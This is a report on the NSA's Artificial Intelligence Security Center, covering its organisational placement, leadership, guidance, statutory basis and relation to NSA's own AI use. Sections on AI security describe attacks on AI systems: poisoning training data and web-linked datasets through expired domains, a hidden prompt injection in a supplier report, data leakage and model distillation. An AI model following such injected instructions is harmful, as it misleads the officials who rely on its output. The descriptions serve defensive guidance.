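# Where the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center sits within the agency

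## The NSA units that house the center, and its founding in 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC, or "the center") is a unit of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. Gen. Paul Nakasone, then NSA's director, announced it on 28 September 2023. It works on AI security, which means protecting an AI system's data, model, abilities and development process from attack, theft and damage. NSA put it inside the existing Cybersecurity Collaboration Center (CCC), which works with companies and other outside partners and is part of the larger Cybersecurity Directorate. The center's official name has been the Super Intelligence Security Center since October 2026. According to reports from September 2026, NSA is replacing its directorates, so the 2023 arrangement may no longer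 hold.

### Two missions and a directorate

The center belongs to the cybersecurity side of the NSA. The agency's other mission is signals intelligence (SIGINT), which comes from intercepting foreign communications and other electronic signals.

NSA's cybersecurity mission covers three things, which the agency names in its yearly cybersecurity review (NSA, 2023). It does not extend to American computers in general. The first is national security systems (NSS), the networks that hold classified information or that US military and intelligence work otherwise depends on. More than 50 departments and agencies own or operate them, and NSA's director is the "National Manager" for them. The second is the defense industrial base (DIB), the companies that design, build and maintain the military's systems. Small businesses make up more than 70% of the DIB, and few of them could hold off a foreign state's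 hackers alone. The third is the Department of Defense itself.

In 2019 NSA reorganized this work under a new Cybersecurity Directorate. Pittore (2019) explained in *FAQ*, on NSA's website, that the directorate would unify the agency's foreign intelligence and cyber defense missions and work to eradicate threats to NSS and the DIB. It would also help NSA share information with the people defending those networks and work with US Cyber Command, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Anne Neuberger, the first Director of Cybersecurity, reported directly to Nakasone. The directorate began work on 1 October 2019, when UPI (2019) reported that it would focus initially on the DIB and weapons security.

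"Unify" meant that NSA's defenders would draw on what its interceptors learned, not that the two missions would become one. Rob Joyce, who succeeded Neuberger, argued in the agency's review for 2021 that SIGINT lets NSA see what foreign hackers are doing, and that NSA can turn that knowledge into technical advice for others. In the same review, NSA (2021) described the directorate as a more public-facing organization that had brought together threat intelligence, vulnerability analysis, cryptography and defensive operations.

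### An office outside the fence

According to CyberScoop's *‘No guns, no guards, no gates.’ NSA opens up to outsiders*, Neuberger conceived the CCC in 2019, while she was running the directorate. Morgan Adamski, a longtime cyber threat analyst, took charge of it in October 2020, and it opened that December. NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, is a poor place to meet the public, so the CCC occupies 36,000 square feet in an ordinary business park a few miles from the main campus. The space has Wi-Fi and windows, and about three quarters of it is unclassified.

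The location determines who can take part. NSA's staff normally work on top-secret networks, which most people who defend company networks cannot use. SC Magazine quoted Nakasone describing the CCC as a "culture change" for the agency. He asked why NSA was not on unclassified networks if all its partners worked there. In FCW's *Proactive partnerships to protect critical systems* (2021), Adamski said NSA had created the CCC expressly to work with industry, government and academia in an unclassified setting. Some classified rooms remain for partners with clearances.

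NSA also had a legal reason to work with companies. CBS News' *Secretive NSA opens doors to new "collaboration center" as cyberthreats mount*, a report on a press visit in June 2021, describes Nakasone's complaint to Congress that US laws and policies restrict what NSA and Cyber Command can observe inside the country. Foreign hackers know this and route their attacks through American infrastructure. Companies can see traffic on their own networks that NSA often cannot, though NSA may know from intercepted communications who is behind an attack and what they want.

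Adamski explained how the exchange works in a 2023 episode of the podcast WE'RE IN!, *Morgan Adamski on Cybersecurity Collaboration, Nation-State Threats and Transparency at NSA*. A company may already know that an internet address is malicious but lack the context. If NSA can add that the address belongs to a particular state's hacking group, the company can follow its prepared plan for that group and put the right defenses in place. NSA can often share this without exposing its methods because, as she put it, "what we know is less sensitive than how we know it." Much of the exchange happens online rather than in the CCC's building.

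The CCC grew from fewer than 10 partners to more than 110 in its first year, and NSA counted more than 750 by the end of 2023. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, a frequent collaborator, told CyberScoop that information flowed both ways, whereas in earlier dealings the government took information and gave nothing back. Padraic O'Reilly of CyberSaint, a firm that works with defense companies, said that many small and medium-sized contractors were not yet "mature enough" to use the intelligence NSA was offering. Firms without security staff can do little with it, and the CCC has tried to help them with free services, including one that blocks connections to known malicious sites.

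### The chain from the agency to the center

The center therefore sits three levels down. NSA contains the Cybersecurity Directorate, the directorate contains the CCC, and the CCC contains the center.

NSA has repeatedly said that the center sits within the CCC. Nakasone announced it as part of the CCC, and NSA (2023) wrote in a press release of 19 December 2023 that it had inaugurated the center "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center". NSA lists the center on the CCC's web page as one of five offerings, alongside security services for contractors, standards and certifications, partnerships, and academic outreach. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's own page under its new name, still places it in the CCC. The directorate's place in the agency is equally clear from NSA's 2019 announcement.

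The link between the directorate and the CCC is less clearly documented. CBS News reported that the directorate runs the CCC, but NSA usually only implies this. In a summary of its cybersecurity work in 2020, NSA listed partnerships made "through our Cybersecurity Collaboration Center" among the achievements that followed the directorate's creation. Joyce, writing as head of the directorate, also called the CCC "our" center. Adamski traced the CCC's origin to the founding of the directorate, but when a podcast host asked how the center related to the rest of NSA, she said only that it was part of the larger organization and acted as a bridge between the private sector and the whole agency.

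These statements are consistent, and there is little reason to doubt the CBS account. But the claim that the center belonged to the Cybersecurity Directorate depends on two links, and NSA explicitly states only one of them.

### The announcement of 28 September 2023

Nakasone announced the center at the National Press Club in Washington and traced it to a study that NSA had recently completed. Matishak's *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says* reported that NSA and Cyber Command, which Nakasone also led, had each just reviewed how they would use AI, and that one finding was a "clear need" to focus on AI security.

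The finding stemmed from NSS owners and DIB companies buying, building and installing more AI, and from foreign adversaries moving quickly with their own. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) reports that Nakasone expected those adversaries to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. The Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) adds that the study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

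Nakasone defined AI security as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". A system can learn the wrong thing if someone tampers with its training data, do the wrong thing if an attacker manipulates it in use, and reveal the wrong thing if someone gets it to disclose secrets. He also included preventing foreign actors from stealing American AI capabilities.

The tasks he gave the center follow from that definition. It would be NSA's "focal point" for applying foreign intelligence to AI security, and would contribute to best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. The stated goal was to develop, integrate and adopt AI securely in NSS and the DIB. The center would also help companies understand threats to their intellectual property, and it would work with industry, national laboratories, universities, the intelligence agencies,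 the Defense Department and selected foreign partners.

Most of these tasks are advisory. Nakasone spoke of contributing, promoting and helping, and the accounts of his speech do not mention any power to approve or forbid an AI system. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an official Defense Department report, describes an entity that would "oversee" the development and integration of AI in national security systems, but Nakasone's own words do not support that much authority.

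Nakasone's reason for choosing the CCC, as Breaking Defense reported it, was that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". That explains why the center belongs on the cybersecurity side of NSA, but a separate office in the directorate would also have fit. The case for the CCC in particular must rest on the work he wanted the center to do. Companies build much of the AI that NSA wanted to protect, and the CCC already had the building, the channels and the habit of talking to companies. As an example of what such work could achieve, Nakasone said that in 2022 the CCC had enabled NSA and private analysts to stop Chinese government hackers from breaching part of the DIB (The Washington Times, 2023).

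Nakasone also explained why the job should fall to NSA, citing the agency's talent, its knowledge of threats, its authority over national security systems and its existing work with the defense industrial base, in remarks quoted by MeriTalk. Matishak noted that he did not name a leader or give a size for the center, and Defense One noted that he set no date for full operation.

### What the center took over

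Press accounts differed on how much existing work the NSA was moving into the center. Matishak wrote that the agency was "consolidating its various artificial intelligence efforts into a new hub." Read literally, that phrase would include the AI tools NSA analysts use to sort intercepted communications. The Washington Times opened its story by saying the agency was getting an AI "makeover", but then described a unit for AI cybersecurity.

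Breaking Defense, Defense One, MeriTalk and Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* all described the move more narrowly, as covering only work on AI security. Clark did too, although his opening about oversight was looser.

Nakasone limited the consolidation to work on AI security. Inside Defense quoted his speech: "NSA is consolidating its various AI security-related activities into a new entity". He used almost the same wording that December in his letter at the front of NSA's 2023 review, so the qualifier "security-related" was deliberate. He did not say in either statement that NSA's use of AI for its own intelligence work would move into the CCC. The broader version may have come from the study behind the announcement, which did cover NSA's use of AI, or from shortening a clumsy phrase.

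Breaking Defense and Defense One wrote that *all* of NSA's AI security work would come together in the center, but Nakasone said "various" activities in both his letter and his speech. He did not list them in the letter or in the quoted parts of the speech. He can reasonably be read as meaning most or all of the work, but his words do not rule out that some of it stayed elsewhere in the agency.

### Joyce's account of the center

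Rob Joyce led the division above the center as Director of Cybersecurity when the center opened, and he described the center in his letter in the 2023 review. He wrote that AI was both a threat and an opportunity, and that it was spreading faster than companies and governments could agree on norms and standards for it. The same tools might give defenders new abilities and make attackers stronger.

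His description of the center largely matches Nakasone's, including the phrase "focal point", but he put more weight on the exchange with companies. The center would apply NSA's signals intelligence and technical expertise, and work with industry to help companies understand, prevent and mitigate threats to AI. The CCC already used this method for other subjects. Joyce explained the reasoning bluntly in 2022, when he said of the CCC as a whole that knowing something does nobody any good if NSA does not act on it.

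In November 2023, Joyce also commented on AI security in general, rather than on the center, in a remark that ExecutiveGov (2023) quoted in a report on new guidance for building AI systems securely. He wished engineers could go back and build security into the internet from the start, and he thought they still had that chance with AI. If he was right, advice to developers is most useful while they are still designing their systems, which is an argument for a center that companies can easily reach.

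By then the center had started work. Clark reported in *NSA Focuses on Talent as Pace of Technology Quickens* that Nakasone said late in 2023 that the center had begun to bring partners together. Nakasone also mentioned a recent publication on AI security with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ and others. Neither his speech nor Joyce's letter named a head for the center or gave a number of staff. Those details were left to Joyce's successor, Dave Luber, who became Director of Cybersecurity in April 2024.

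## The center's staff, remit and partners under Dave Luber, 2024 to 2025

Dave Luber took over from Joyce on 1 April 2024, six months after Nakasone announced the center. NSA's press release, *National Security Agency Announces Dave Luber as Director of Cybersecurity* (2024), describes a career of more than 37 years but does not mention the center. Luber had been the top civilian at US Cyber Command, deputy director of cybersecurity at NSA, and chief of the agency's Remote Operations Center, which breaks into foreign networks.

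Tahira Mammen was already the center's chief by then, and Luber seems to have spoken publicly about the center only occasionally. Much of the detail about its work in this period comes from Kristina Walter, who ran the CCC, and from NSA publications.

### Luber's statements

Luber gave his fullest description of the center in *Cybersecurity is National Security*, a podcast episode that NSA released in September 2024. He said the agency had set the center up "six months ago", so he probably recorded it that spring. He listed three main objectives. The center would detect and counter foreign threats to the AI that the government wants to use in national security systems. It would build "deep partnerships" with industry and with the military and intelligence users of AI. It would also develop and promote best practices for securing AI, with more publications to follow the one it had just issued.

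Luber described the center's place only as "within the National Security Agency". When a host later asked about the CCC, he described it without mentioning the center. His example of what the CCC's partnerships with industry produce was a 2023 guide, unrelated to AI, to finding Chinese hackers who hide by using a computer's ordinary built-in commands. More than a dozen companies contributed to the guide.

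The hosts also asked Luber where he saw the agency in five or ten years. He named the cybersecurity workforce, network designs that assume an intruder will get in, and encryption that a quantum computer could not break, but did not mention AI security. One unscripted answer should not carry much weight, but it fits the fact that the center was a small part of what he ran.

Luber's other statements are mostly about the larger organizations. When the center published its first guidance on 15 April 2024, NSA (2024) quoted him as saying that AI can also "present opportunities for malicious activity" and that NSA was "uniquely positioned" to offer guidance, AI expertise and threat analysis. He was describing the agency as a whole. In October 2024 he appeared on the McCrary Institute's podcast Cyber Focus, in the episode *Signals Intelligence, Zero Trust, and the Next Generation Workforce*. The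 institute's summary and published quotations cover the CCC and the directorate, which he said combined the strengths of NSA's two missions, but do not mention the center.

### Three tenets and their products

Luber's objectives closely match the "tenets" NSA lists for the center on its website: to detect and counter vulnerabilities, to advance partnerships with industry and experts, and to develop, evaluate and promote best practices. The main difference is that Luber spoke of foreign *threats* to AI in national security systems, while the first tenet covers *vulnerabilities* that affect the country and its allies. Universities and companies can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a system, but NSA can add the intelligence usually needed to know which foreign service plans to exploit them.

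The tenet on best practices has the clearest public product. The center's first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, was written for national security system owners and defense industrial base companies that run AI systems built by someone else. NSA said the center also planned to cover other topics, including data security, model security, testing, and incident recovery.

The same document is the best public evidence for the tenet on partnerships, at least those with other governments. The center produced it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Partnerships with companies are harder to document. Walter said in September 2024 that her team intended to publish advisories jointly with AI companies, but NSA's online list of its AI-related releases through December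 2025 does not identify one. The list omits the April 2024 guidance, so it is incomplete and such an advisory may exist.

NSA has not publicly identified any product for the tenet on detecting and countering vulnerabilities. The center may still have done such work, since a warning to a company that a foreign service is targeting its model would normally stay private, and much of the evidence behind it would be classified.

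The closest thing to a publicly known task for the center came from President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which the White House (2024) issued that October. It directed NSA, "acting through AISC", to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats where appropriate. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the same memorandum gave the center 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of AI models for offensive cyber threats. This would have gone well beyond giving advice. The deadline fell in February 2025, and there appears to be no public account of whether the center met it. The order lapsed when President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

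### How the center and the CCC divided the work

Walter took over the CCC in June 2024 and described its work in two accounts that autumn. She told The Washington Times (2024) that the CCC had more than 1,000 partners, which the newspaper called cybersecurity companies. For AI, she said, her team was forming far fewer partnerships, with the "big frontier companies" that build the most advanced models, and was "really focused on quality over quantity there".

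Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2024* (2024) gives the same total but calls them "industry partners" and includes large defense contractors. That term fits the CCC's purpose better.

Walter said more than 1,200 companies had enrolled in the CCC's free services for defense contractors. These services met some of the security requirements the Defense Department was about to impose on its suppliers.

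Walter told Federal News Network that the center worked to stop foreign hackers from stealing the intellectual property in AI models, sought partnerships with frontier companies and universities, and published guidance. It drew on the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center's experience in cybersecurity and on NSA's years of research into how people could use or abuse AI. She said NSA's concern was limited to "the cybersecurity aspect of AI security", meaning flaws that an attacker could exploit and the secure use of AI in the defense industrial base and national security systems.

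The small number of AI partners makes sense because only a few companies build frontier models, and each has a very large number of users. The CCC, by contrast, gains by enrolling as many defense contractors as it can, since there are tens of thousands of them and each has a network to protect. Walter wanted to tell the AI companies what NSA knew about states that were attacking AI or using it maliciously, so that the companies could disrupt the activity "at scale". A company that learns how a hostile service uses its model, for example, can act against that use everywhere at once.

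Walter would not identify the companies. She said NSA chose them based on their likely effect on national security. The Washington Times noted that Nakasone had joined OpenAI's board after leaving NSA, and Walter said her team had not dealt with him in that role. She insisted that the CCC's work with companies played no part in American offensive cyber operations, and that companies could do what they wanted with the information NSA gave them.

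Walter ran the CCC, yet she described the AI partnerships as her own team's work. The division was therefore by subject and type of partner, within a single organization. NSA's *Cybersecurity Collaboration Center Contact Form* gave outsiders the same choice, listing "Artificial Intelligence Security Center" and defense contractor services as separate areas of concern. The form also listed a partnership with the "NSA Cybersecurity Directorate" as an option, which is slight evidence for the poorly documented link between the directorate and the CCC.

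Gen. Timothy Haugh, who had succeeded Nakasone as NSA's director and head of Cyber Command, spoke at the same Washington conference where Walter gave her interview to The Washington Times. The Department of Defense's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology* (2024) quotes him as saying that NSA could provide value by focusing on the security of AI, by which he meant both protecting intellectual property and "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly". Walter's account was similar but put more emphasis on the companies. The article reports that the center was "paying dividends" but gives no examples.

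### Staff and budget

Tahira Mammen had led the center since December 2023, according to *Tahira Mammen*, her biography from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a professional association. She joined NSA in 2005 through a program for mathematicians, spent more than a decade in computer network operations, and was cybersecurity director at NSA's Texas site before taking the post. She has degrees in mathematics, Russian linguistics and statistics.

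INSA describes Tahira Mammen's job as driving "the Agency's adoption and use of secure AI systems" through work with outside experts. That sounds more inward-looking than Luber's or Walter's descriptions, because it concerns the AI that NSA uses. FedScoop's *Tahira Mammen* gives the more familiar description, that she directs research, standards and partnerships to protect AI across government and industry. Both descriptions could be true, and a line in a biography is weak evidence of a unit's formal duties. In September 2024 she appeared on NSA's podcast with Vinh Nguyen, the agency's Chief Responsible AI Officer.

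NSA does not appear to have published a headcount, budget or recruitment target for the center. The Washington Times called it "growing" in 2024 but gave no number. The lack of a budget figure is unsurprising, since Congress sets the amounts for intelligence activities in a classified schedule. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the center had a dozen people or several hundred, and the number of its publications is a poor guide to its size.

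### The May 2025 guidance on AI data

On 22 May 2025, the NSA announced the center's guidance on data security, one of the topics it had promised a year earlier (NSA, 2025). *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025) lists the center as an author, along with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Canada's agency had joined the 2024 guidance but is not listed on this one.

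The intended readers are organizations that use AI in their daily work, including NSS owners, the DIB, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. NSA's own cybersecurity mission doesn't cover all of these groups, which helps explain why CISA, whose work includes civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, was a co-author.

The agencies recommend ten practices because an attacker who can change a model's data can change its behavior. Several of these practices help an organization check where data came from and whether anyone has altered it. The agencies advise organizations to record the origin of their data and every later change in a log that nobody can alter without detection. They also recommend computing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that no longer matches if the data changes, and having anyone who revises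 a dataset digitally sign the revision.

Most of the other practices are standard data protection, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion. Under one of them, an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. On a classified network, a summary of secret documents would therefore be secret too, even if it looked harmless.

The document then covers risks from the data supply chain, deliberately "poisoned" data, and data drift. Its best examples concern the supply chain. Some large training datasets are lists of links to material on other people's websites. If the owner of a site lets its web address expire, an attacker can buy the address and replace the material, and developers who download the dataset later will get the attacker's version. The agencies estimate that buying enough addresses for an effective attack costs about $1,000 in many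 cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset. To defend against this, the compiler of the list can publish a hash of each item, and developers can discard anything that no longer matches.

Wikipedia releases copies of its content twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a release and leave editors no time to remove them. Research from 2023 suggested that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. They concede that neither measure would reliably catch subtle changes that look valid to a human reader.

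Data drift can lower a system's accuracy without any attacker, because the world changes and the data the system receives stops resembling the data it learned from. The agencies' rule of thumb is that a slow decline suggests drift, while a sudden change suggests tampering. An attacker could presumably exploit that rule by working slowly. The document also covers statistical bias and accidental duplicates, so its scope is somewhat broader than the "cybersecurity aspect" that Walter had described.

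This advice is useful, but the figures on poisoning come from published industry research rather than intercepted communications. Nakasone had wanted the center to be NSA's focal point for applying foreign intelligence to AI security. If it was doing so, the results were more likely to reach companies privately than to appear in a public document like this one. The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies admit that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering bad data out of the huge collections that train frontier models.

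### The center in law

For its first 15 months, the center existed because NSA's director had decided to create it. The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defense act. Section 6504 gave the director 90 days to establish an Artificial Intelligence Security Center "within the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center". The center was already there, so the section in effect made an existing arrangement a legal requirement. Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) described it that way and noted that the center had already begun the work the bill assigned to it.

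Congress gave the center two specific functions. It must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which the act defines as techniques for learning about an AI system, or how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the security of that system or a connected one. It must also promote secure AI adoption among managers of national security systems and in the defense industrial base. A final clause lets NSA's director add other functions. The text does not mention partnerships with frontier companies, so they rest on that clause or on the agency's general powers. Congress did not give the center any authority to approve or block an AI system.

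The law has no expiry date. The NSA's director may close the center, but not before December 2027, three years after enactment. At least six months before closing it, the director must send the congressional intelligence committees a report explaining the decision and covering the center's effectiveness and the resources involved.

These rules cover closing the center and do not mention moving it. But Congress specified the CCC as its location, so a director who moved it to another part of NSA would depart from the text of the law. Section 6504 does not mention the Cybersecurity Directorate, so NSA could reorganize the levels above the CCC without breaching the section, as long as the CCC remained and still contained the center.

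In December 2025 Congress amended the section through *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), which expanded the center's functions to include guidance against the theft of AI technology by hostile states. It did not change the requirement to keep the center in the CCC.

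## Securing AI and using AI for signals intelligence

The center's job, given to it by Congress, is to secure AI, which means keeping attackers from corrupting, manipulating or stealing systems that companies, military commands and other agencies build or run. NSA also uses AI for signals intelligence, with software that sorts and searches what the agency has intercepted, but it does not appear to have ever publicly given the center that work.

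| | Securing AI | Using AI for signals intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep attackers from interfering with AI systems or stealing them | Find useful intelligence in more data than people can read |
| Customers | Owners of national security systems, defense companies, AI developers | National leaders and military forces |
| Officials | The center's chief and, above her, the Director of Cybersecurity | No single head whom NSA has named publicly |
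| Secrecy | Much of the advice is public; most evidence about attackers is not | Almost entirely secret; officials speak in general terms |
| Output | Guidance, warnings and threat information | Intelligence reports |

NSA publishes guidance on securing AI because it has to reach customers such as small defense contractors, few of whose staff will have clearances. It has published guidance for developers of AI systems and, in December 2025, for organizations that connect AI to industrial equipment. NSA is more secretive about its analysts' AI tools because a description of what a tool looks for could reveal to a foreign government what NSA can intercept.

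Some AI security work is also secret. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that directs NSA to run a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The aim is defensive, but the government may withhold a model's score from its developer. A company can decline to provide its model for early testing, but NSA can still designate it a "covered frontier model" without the company's consent.

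### What NSA means by AI security

NSA still defines AI security as keeping AI systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", a phrase Nakasone used in 2023. The definition appears on the center's web page, where "SI", for super intelligence, has replaced "AI".

Data poisoning, which the center covered in its 2025 guidance, makes a system learn the wrong thing. Suppose a defense contractor trains a model to recognize malicious software, and an attacker adds samples of his own malware to the training set, labeled as harmless. The finished model catches most malicious programs but misses his.

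An attacker can make an AI system do the wrong thing without tampering with its training, by manipulating the input it receives later. He might hide a sentence in a supplier's report that tells any AI assistant reading it to rate the supplier as low risk. An official who asks for a summary then gets a misleading one. Such threats are hard to notice, according to The Cipher Brief's *Counter AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, because they can compromise a system without changing its code, and the system still works normally most of the time.

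An AI system can reveal information it shouldn't, as when an outsider's questions get a company's chatbot to repeat part of a confidential design file. A model's answers can also help a competitor copy it. In "distillation", a developer collects a large number of answers from someone else's model and trains a new model on them. NSA, the FBI and CISA have issued an advisory about China-based companies doing this to American AI companies on an industrial scale. NSA's notice does not mention the center, but the subject fits the work on AI theft that Congress added to the center's functions in 2025.

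NSA limits "the wrong thing" to attacks, theft and damage, though the phrase alone could cover almost any failure. A chatbot that makes up a court case without anyone's interference is unreliable, but that is not mainly a security problem under this definition. The definition also doesn't address whether NSA's own use of AI is lawful or accurate.

NSA describes securing AI as an extension of the secure software development that cybersecurity specialists already practice. AI adds more to protect, including the training data, the software used for training and the model's abilities. That supports Nakasone's view that the work belongs on the cybersecurity side of the agency.

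### What officials have said about NSA's own use of AI

NSA used AI long before it created the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. In early 2026, Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for NSA director, gave written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd*. He said he understood that the agency had worked on AI for more than six decades, starting with pattern recognition in encrypted data. He also wrote that AI lets NSA find threats and insights that human analysts could not find alone.

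At the 2023 event where Nakasone announced the center, someone asked him about using AI to automate the analysis of threats and alerts. He replied that American intelligence and defense agencies already used AI. "AI helps us, but our decisions are made by humans," he said, according to the Associated Press. He was stating a general principle for those agencies and did not describe any particular NSA system or how much work software might do before a person decides.

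Gilbert Herrera, NSA's Director of Research in 2024, described AI as a force multiplier for the agency's work, in remarks reported by MeriTalk. He said it could assist human analysts, find new insights in old data and speed up decisions. He thought large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had properties that "one normally expects from a human" and that earlier machine learning had lacked. He also worried that openly released models let anyone with a home laptop do remarkable things, for good or ill, that had previously taken a great deal of computing power.

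Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* reports that NSA takes in foreign communications and signals from radar and weapons systems. "Volume has always been a problem," David Imbordino, who heads the Cybersecurity Directorate, said in September 2026. He wanted AI to "triage so much more" of the data, sorting it so that analysts could reach the valuable parts sooner, which might greatly speed up work that takes days or weeks. He was describing a plan more than a result, saying NSA was "looking at" how to do this.

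Triage makes Nakasone's principle harder to apply because software selects the evidence on which a person bases the final decision. If software picks a thousand messages out of a million, an analyst can judge those thousand carefully and still know nothing about the rest. NSA does not appear to have explained publicly how it checks what such tools leave out.

In August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said that the agency's use of AI would always need a human to "double-, triple-check" that it complied with the law, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Compliance matters because NSA's foreign collection also picks up Americans' communications. An article in Just Security argues that applying language models to this material would expand what the government can do with it, weaken the rules meant to limit that, and undermine the standards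 meant to keep intelligence reliable.

Some rules for this kind of use exist. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued interim guidance on buying and using foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products run. The guidance was the first to apply Executive Order 12333, a central presidential order on intelligence activities, to these models. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) calls it an important first step. Better protection against hackers would not solve the difficulty the paper identifies, which is that the existing rules assume databases, and AI models do not work like databases.

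### How NSA divided the work

*AI and the Future of National Security* (2024), an episode of NSA's No Such Podcast, shows how the agency divided these subjects between officials. Mammen talked about what NSA was doing to help secure AI as organizations put it to use. Vinh Nguyen, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, explained how NSA had researched AI and what uses it had already found.

NSA thus had someone other than the center's chief speak about the agency's own use of AI. Nguyen's title suggests that he dealt with the conditions for using AI responsibly across the agency, but it doesn't show that he ran the tools that process intercepted communications. The choice of podcast speakers also may not reflect how NSA is organized. Still, the split between securing AI and using it is consistent with nearly everything else NSA has published about the center. The main exception is the line in Mammen's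 INSA biography about driving the agency's own adoption of secure AI.

The Research Directorate had a third role, which Herrera described to The Record as watching developments in universities and industry and helping to keep technological change from surprising the agency, partly by developing tools for NSA's missions. NSA's *The Cutting Edge of Classified* (2024) presents language models as useful for both signals intelligence and cybersecurity.

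In 2024, Mammen's center worked on security, Herrera's researchers developed tools, and Nguyen dealt with responsible use. None of these accounts identifies who was in charge of AI in day-to-day signals intelligence. That may change if NSA gives AI its own mission center, as reports in September 2026 said it would.

### Where the two jobs meet

The center relies on what NSA learns from signals intelligence. Suppose NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss stealing an American AI model. The interception is signals intelligence, and AI may have helped an analyst find the messages. The center can then warn the developer, much as the CCC warns companies about other threats.

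Rudd, who was not yet at the agency, described this combination in his answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He wrote that the center "fuses NSA's expertise in AI research, cybersecurity, and foreign intelligence" to detect and reduce threats to AI systems. He added that, as he understood it, NSA had greatly expanded its sharing of threat information with defense companies and AI companies. He also explicitly placed the center within the directorate responsible for cybersecurity, a link that readers mostly have to infer from NSA's own publications.

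The Cybersecurity Directorate also uses AI. In its September report, Defense One wrote that Imbordino's directorate focuses on both intelligence collection and cyberdefense, though this does not mean he runs all of NSA's interception. The directorate's founders wanted it to draw on foreign intelligence, and its analysts need to study the hackers they are trying to stop. Imbordino therefore had good reason to discuss sorting collected data, even though his directorate's mission is defense.

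NSA has published at least one example of AI in defensive analysis. The Next Wave (2025), the agency's technology journal, introduces a project in which NSA and the Georgia Tech Research Institute used language models to help forecast cyber threats. The project was meant to help defenders, but it used AI rather than securing it. Both of NSA's missions use AI, but only the cybersecurity mission is responsible for securing other organizations' AI.

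Defense One, citing The New York Times, reported in August 2026 that NSA was experimenting with Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is very good at finding software flaws. NSA was using it to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Mythos is also the kind of valuable American model that the center is supposed to help protect from theft.

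Kosiba said that month that NSA wanted access to "all the models", but did not say on what terms. Defense One noted that NSA might use a model through the developer's service, run it on government computers or use it to test classified networks. All three would make NSA a user of the model, so an AI company may deal with the agency as both a protector and a customer.

### The problem of mixed incentives

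NSA breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, so it can have reasons both to disclose a flaw and to keep it secret. If it discovered a way to manipulate a widely used AI model, telling the developer would protect American users but could also close off a way into foreign systems that run the same model. Critics do not appear to have made this argument about the center specifically.

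Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects to NSA's role in judging which models have dangerous hacking abilities. Because the benchmark is classified, researchers and journalists cannot find out where the threshold is or whether NSA applies it consistently. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. She accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since a public benchmark might help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect.

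Her argument is about secrecy and accountability, and she does not claim that NSA would leave a flaw open so that it could exploit it. But she predicts that very few foreign governments will trust NSA to certify AI systems. The agency's mixed incentives would give them a good reason not to, since a government that NSA spies on can hardly be sure the agency would tell it about every weakness.

NSA does not appear to have replied to Hickok. The closest thing to an answer is Kristina Walter's assurance in 2024 that the CCC's work with companies played no part in American offensive operations. Her assurance does not cover what the rest of NSA does with flaws it finds itself.

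Senator Mark Warner asked Rudd whether he would put the overall security of national security systems first, even when it conflicted with narrower mission objectives, and Rudd wrote "Yes." But Warner was asking about military commands that fail to adopt adequate security measures, so the answer does not settle what NSA would do with a flaw that its own hackers wanted to use.

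## New leaders, a new name and a reorganization, 2025 to 2026

Luber retired on 30 May 2025, eight days after NSA announced the center's guidance on AI data. The Cybersecurity Directorate then had no permanent head for about a year. By the end of 2026, Congress had given the center a new duty, NSA had changed its name, and reporters had learned of a plan to replace the directorate.

### Turnover in the directorate

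Luber left in the spring, after the Trump administration fired Gen. Haugh in April and while NSA was trying to cut 8% of its civilian staff. According to The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end*, Luber took an ordinary retirement after 38 years rather than the early retirement on offer. One of the article's anonymous sources said that his deputy and the directorate's chief operating officer were leaving too.

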